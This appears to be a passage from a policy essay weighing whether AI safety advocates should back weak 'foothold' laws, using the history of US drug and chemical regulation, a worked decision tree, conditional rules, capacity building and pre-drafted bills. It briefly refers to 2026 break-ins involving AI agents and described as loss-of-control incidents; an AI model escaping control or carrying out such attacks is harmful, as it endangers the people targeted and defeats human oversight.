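The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power to regulate industrial chemicals, but it left about 62,000 existing ones on the market without a safety review. To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome remedy that would work. The agency usually needed some evidence of danger before it could make a company run the tests that might provide such evidence.

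The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which was already well known to cause cancer, and issued it in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The agency then largely stopped trying to ban existing chemicals under the Act. Senator Frank Lautenberg introduced his first reform bill in 2005, and Congress passed a major reform in 2016. The reform abolished the "least burdensome" test, required the EPA to review existing chemicals and made it easier to order tests. In 2024 the EPA banned the one kind of asbestos that companies still imported.

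### Why one law grew faster

Congress was slow to strengthen drug law too. It took 32 years to replace the 1906 Act and another 24 to strengthen the 1938 one, compared with 40 years for chemicals. Anyone who supports a weak AI law because weak laws get strengthened later should also explain why this would happen much faster for AI. State legislatures have so far moved faster than Congress did, as Illinois showed, but no state has yet strengthened its own frontier law.

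Drug and chemical regulation differed partly in who had to produce evidence. From 1938, a company that wanted to sell a new drug had to give the FDA safety data, so the agency learned from every application. Under the 1976 Act, the EPA had to prove that a chemical was dangerous, and companies often had no duty to collect the data it needed. A weak law is a better starting point if it requires companies to give the regulator information.

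Drug disasters were also easier to recognise than harm from industrial chemicals. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people within days, and doctors could name the product. An industrial chemical may slightly raise the number of cancers over decades, and nobody can say which patients it harmed. Congress responded to sudden chemical disasters in other ways. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress passed a law on emergency planning and the reporting of toxic releases, but it did not strengthen the EPA's weak power to restrict chemicals.

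The earlier cases of petrol and email raised the possibility that a rule gets corrected only when an organised, powerful group wants it corrected. The 2016 reform fits this idea, because the main chemical industry association supported it, partly because states had begun to restrict chemicals themselves and the reform limited their power to do so. The drug laws fit less well. Drug companies had resisted stronger rules, but public anger, a named culprit and a bill already before Congress were enough to get them passed.

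Neither case shows what would have happened without the weak law. Both houses of Congress had passed chemicals bills in the early 1970s but could not agree on a final text, so if advocates had held out for a better law in 1976, they might have waited many more years for any law. The weak drug law clearly helped, because officials employed under it wrote the next bill, which gave Kelsey the powers she used to keep thalidomide off the American market.

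Like the 1938 drug law, SB 53 makes companies supply information, but like the 1906 Act, it lets them sell a product without first showing that it is safe. It also defines an incident so narrowly that companies don't have to report much of the information that could lead lawmakers to expand the law.

### The danger of relying on a crisis

Both drug reforms needed a disaster, and many people in AI policy expect one to bring about the laws they want. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht thinks it is unwise to rely on this, because a crisis may never come in a useful form. If safeguards stop ordinary criminals from misusing AI, the first serious attack could come from a skilled, well-funded group and be far too large to serve as a warning. Near misses rarely make headlines, and jobs may disappear too gradually to cause alarm.

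A crisis may also pass before anyone connects it to AI. After a large cyberattack on the power grid, officials would first restore power and only much later discover that the attackers had used AI. By then Congress might have passed a law on network security and moved on. Or the crisis may draw attention to something other than frontier models. If a faked video causes a market panic, legislators will write rules about faked videos, and the people they consult will not be experts on frontier models. Leicht adds that the first shock has the most political effect, because after it politicians have taken sides and have laws to point to.

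His essay predates the break-ins of 2026, which contradict part of it. They were close to near misses, yet they attracted enormous attention, and nobody had to investigate for years to find out that AI was responsible, because the companies had disclosed it. The break-ins also concerned loss of control, one of the problems that frontier safety advocates care about most.

But the opportunity to legislate was brief in the Senate. On 10 September 2026, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar on an AI safety bill, prompted largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the election. After the Elixir Sulfanilamide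 disaster, Congress took about eight months to pass a law, and that law followed five years of work on the bill.

Leicht's worry about the wrong crisis still applies to jobs and children, which concern far more voters than loss of control does. He argues in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that most laws written in response to such concerns do little for frontier safety. Someone who cares mainly about unemployment has no reason to support a bill on catastrophic risk if a bill on unemployment is available. Encode tries to overcome this by working with bereaved mothers, actors and social conservatives, and that coalition has helped stop federal preemption. Blocking a bill takes less agreement than writing one, so it is unclear how well the coalition would hold together behind a strict frontier law.

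### A small decision tree

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a strong law would avoid 100 units of harm. A foothold law would avoid 5 units in the years before a strong law could pass, and another 10 later only if no strong law replaces it. Advocates who hold out for a strong law get nothing in the meantime and have a 40 per cent chance of getting one. If they accept the foothold law, that chance becomes q.

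- **Hold out:** 0.4 × 100 = 40.
- **Accept:** 5 + 100q + 10(1 − q) = 15 + 90q.

Accepting is better when 15 + 90q is greater than 40, so q must be above about 28 per cent. If the weak law raises the chance of a strong one to 50 per cent, as its supporters hope, accepting is worth 60. If it cuts the chance to 20 per cent, accepting is worth 33 and advocates should hold out. The weak law can still be worth having if it only somewhat lowers the chance of a strong one.

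The numbers are invented. The table shows how the turning point moves when they change, except for the chance of a strong law without the foothold, which is 40 per cent in every row.

| Assumptions | Value of accepting | Value of holding out | Accept if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 15 + 90q | 40 | about 28% |
| A strong law that follows a foothold comes later and avoids only 80 | 15 + 70q | 40 | about 36% |
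| The foothold avoids only 1 unit at first and 2 later | 3 + 98q | 40 | about 38% |
| A strong law avoids 1,000 | 15 + 990q | 400 | about 39% |
| The foothold is federal and replaces state laws that are just as good | 15 + 90q | 51 | 40% |

For people who fear a catastrophe, the fourth row matters most. If a strong law would prevent vastly more harm than a weak one, the weak law's value depends almost entirely on whether it makes the strong law more or less likely. They should therefore spend less time estimating how much good a modest bill would do in its first year, and more time asking who could amend it and who would want to.

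The last row shows why SB 53 and Anthropic's draft drew different reactions. A federal law that only replaces equally good state laws brings no immediate gain, so it is worth supporting only if it improves the chances of a strong law later. A draft that bars states from going further and gives no agency the power to tighten the rules is more likely to reduce those chances.

Salib's argument concerns the 40 per cent. If advocates have less than a 15 per cent chance of getting a strong law by holding out, they should accept the foothold even if it makes a strong law impossible, because its 15 units are worth more than the chance they give up. In June 2025, the Trump administration was hostile to safety regulation, and it was reasonable to put the chance below 15 per cent for the next few years. That estimate is much harder to defend after the midterms and the break-ins. An advocate could therefore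 have been right to accept SB 53 in 2025 and to refuse a similar federal law in 2027.

Nobody can observe q, and advocates will tend to estimate it in whatever way supports the decision they have already made. The past cases from drug and chemicals regulation are too few and too old to be a reliable check on those estimates.

### Conditional rules

A conditional rule seems to avoid the choice between a weak law now and a better one later. It would be a strong law that imposes no immediate burden, and sceptics of the danger could vote for it because they expect the condition never to occur.

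Writing the condition is the hard part. Karnofsky describes how companies have tried to write such conditions in their voluntary policies. In 2024 Google DeepMind said it would test for models that could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organisations with weak security. If a statute had used those words, lawyers could have argued for months about whether the attacks of autumn 2026 were "fully" automated, because they used AI agents but people chose targets and directed some of the work. Legislators would have to renegotiate the whole law to fix unclear wording, while a company can change it in the next version of its policy.

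Legislators also get little credit for a conditional rule. Leicht points out that they want to show voters they have dealt with a worry, and this kind of law has no visible effect for years, if it ever has one. He thinks it suits subjects the public ignores, and AI is no longer one of them. The rule may not win over opponents either, since the industry fought SB 1047 even though it covered no known model at the time.

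A legislature could combine a conditional duty with a requirement that takes effect immediately, such as incident reporting. Legislators would then have something to show voters, and the reports would help officials judge whether the condition had been met.

### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* lists measures governments could put in place before they decide on strict rules. They want federal reporting requirements, better protection for whistleblowers, secure channels for sharing information and a reserve of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. They would also let an agency define "frontier model" so that the definition can change without a new law. In the United States, they would begin by writing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, into law and increasing its budget, which is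 roughly a tenth of its British equivalent's.

The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They advise people who want much stricter laws to support such measures while still campaigning for more. Leicht reached a similar conclusion in 2024, arguing that new institutions attract less opposition than new rules.

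Events since then give this view some support, and suggest that an institution with useful skills can outlast the policy that created it. When President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, officials dropped the reporting rule that depended on it. But the testing institute survived under a new name, and in June 2026 it tested the new safety filter for Claude Fable 5.

Its weakness is that capacity takes years to build. Winter and Bullock published their essay in April 2026, less than two months before the government withdrew two of Anthropic's models from the market, so governments that started building capacity then were already late. A legislature that has just paid for a new institute may also feel it has done enough. Hashim raises the same objection to a weak law.

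A government with more power over AI companies could also abuse it, so Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. But an alarmed government can find such powers anyway, as the use of export controls in June 2026 showed. A narrow power with a court hearing and an expiry date might be safer.

### Having a strong bill ready

Advocates can also write the law they want, find sponsors and wait for a chance to pass it. The drug laws are good evidence for this approach, since both disasters struck when a bill was already before Congress. Leicht doubts that anyone yet knows what a comprehensive AI law should contain, but still thinks this work is worthwhile because a workable proposal can itself make action politically possible.

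Supporting a draft is less risky than supporting a law, because a draft binds nobody. Representative Scott Peters said he backed Obernolte and Trahan's June draft to develop a better bill, and that the process had worked (Office of Rep. Obernolte). The July bill narrowed the preemption that critics had attacked, but also made that preemption permanent.

A bill written in advance goes out of date like any other. Its drafters choose a compute threshold or a list of dangers, and the crisis may come from a model below the threshold or a danger not on the list. Legislators may also keep the parts that fit the crisis and drop the rest. Kefauver got his stronger safety rules in 1962 but lost most of the measures on drug prices, his main purpose.

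Companies can prepare bills too, and they have more lawyers than advocates do. Anthropic was circulating its draft in Congress by September 2026, while public alarm about the summer's break-ins was still high. Hashim complains that the draft was weaker than a bill written before most of that alarm, when much less seemed politically possible. If advocates have a strong bill of their own, legislators can at least compare a company's draft with it.
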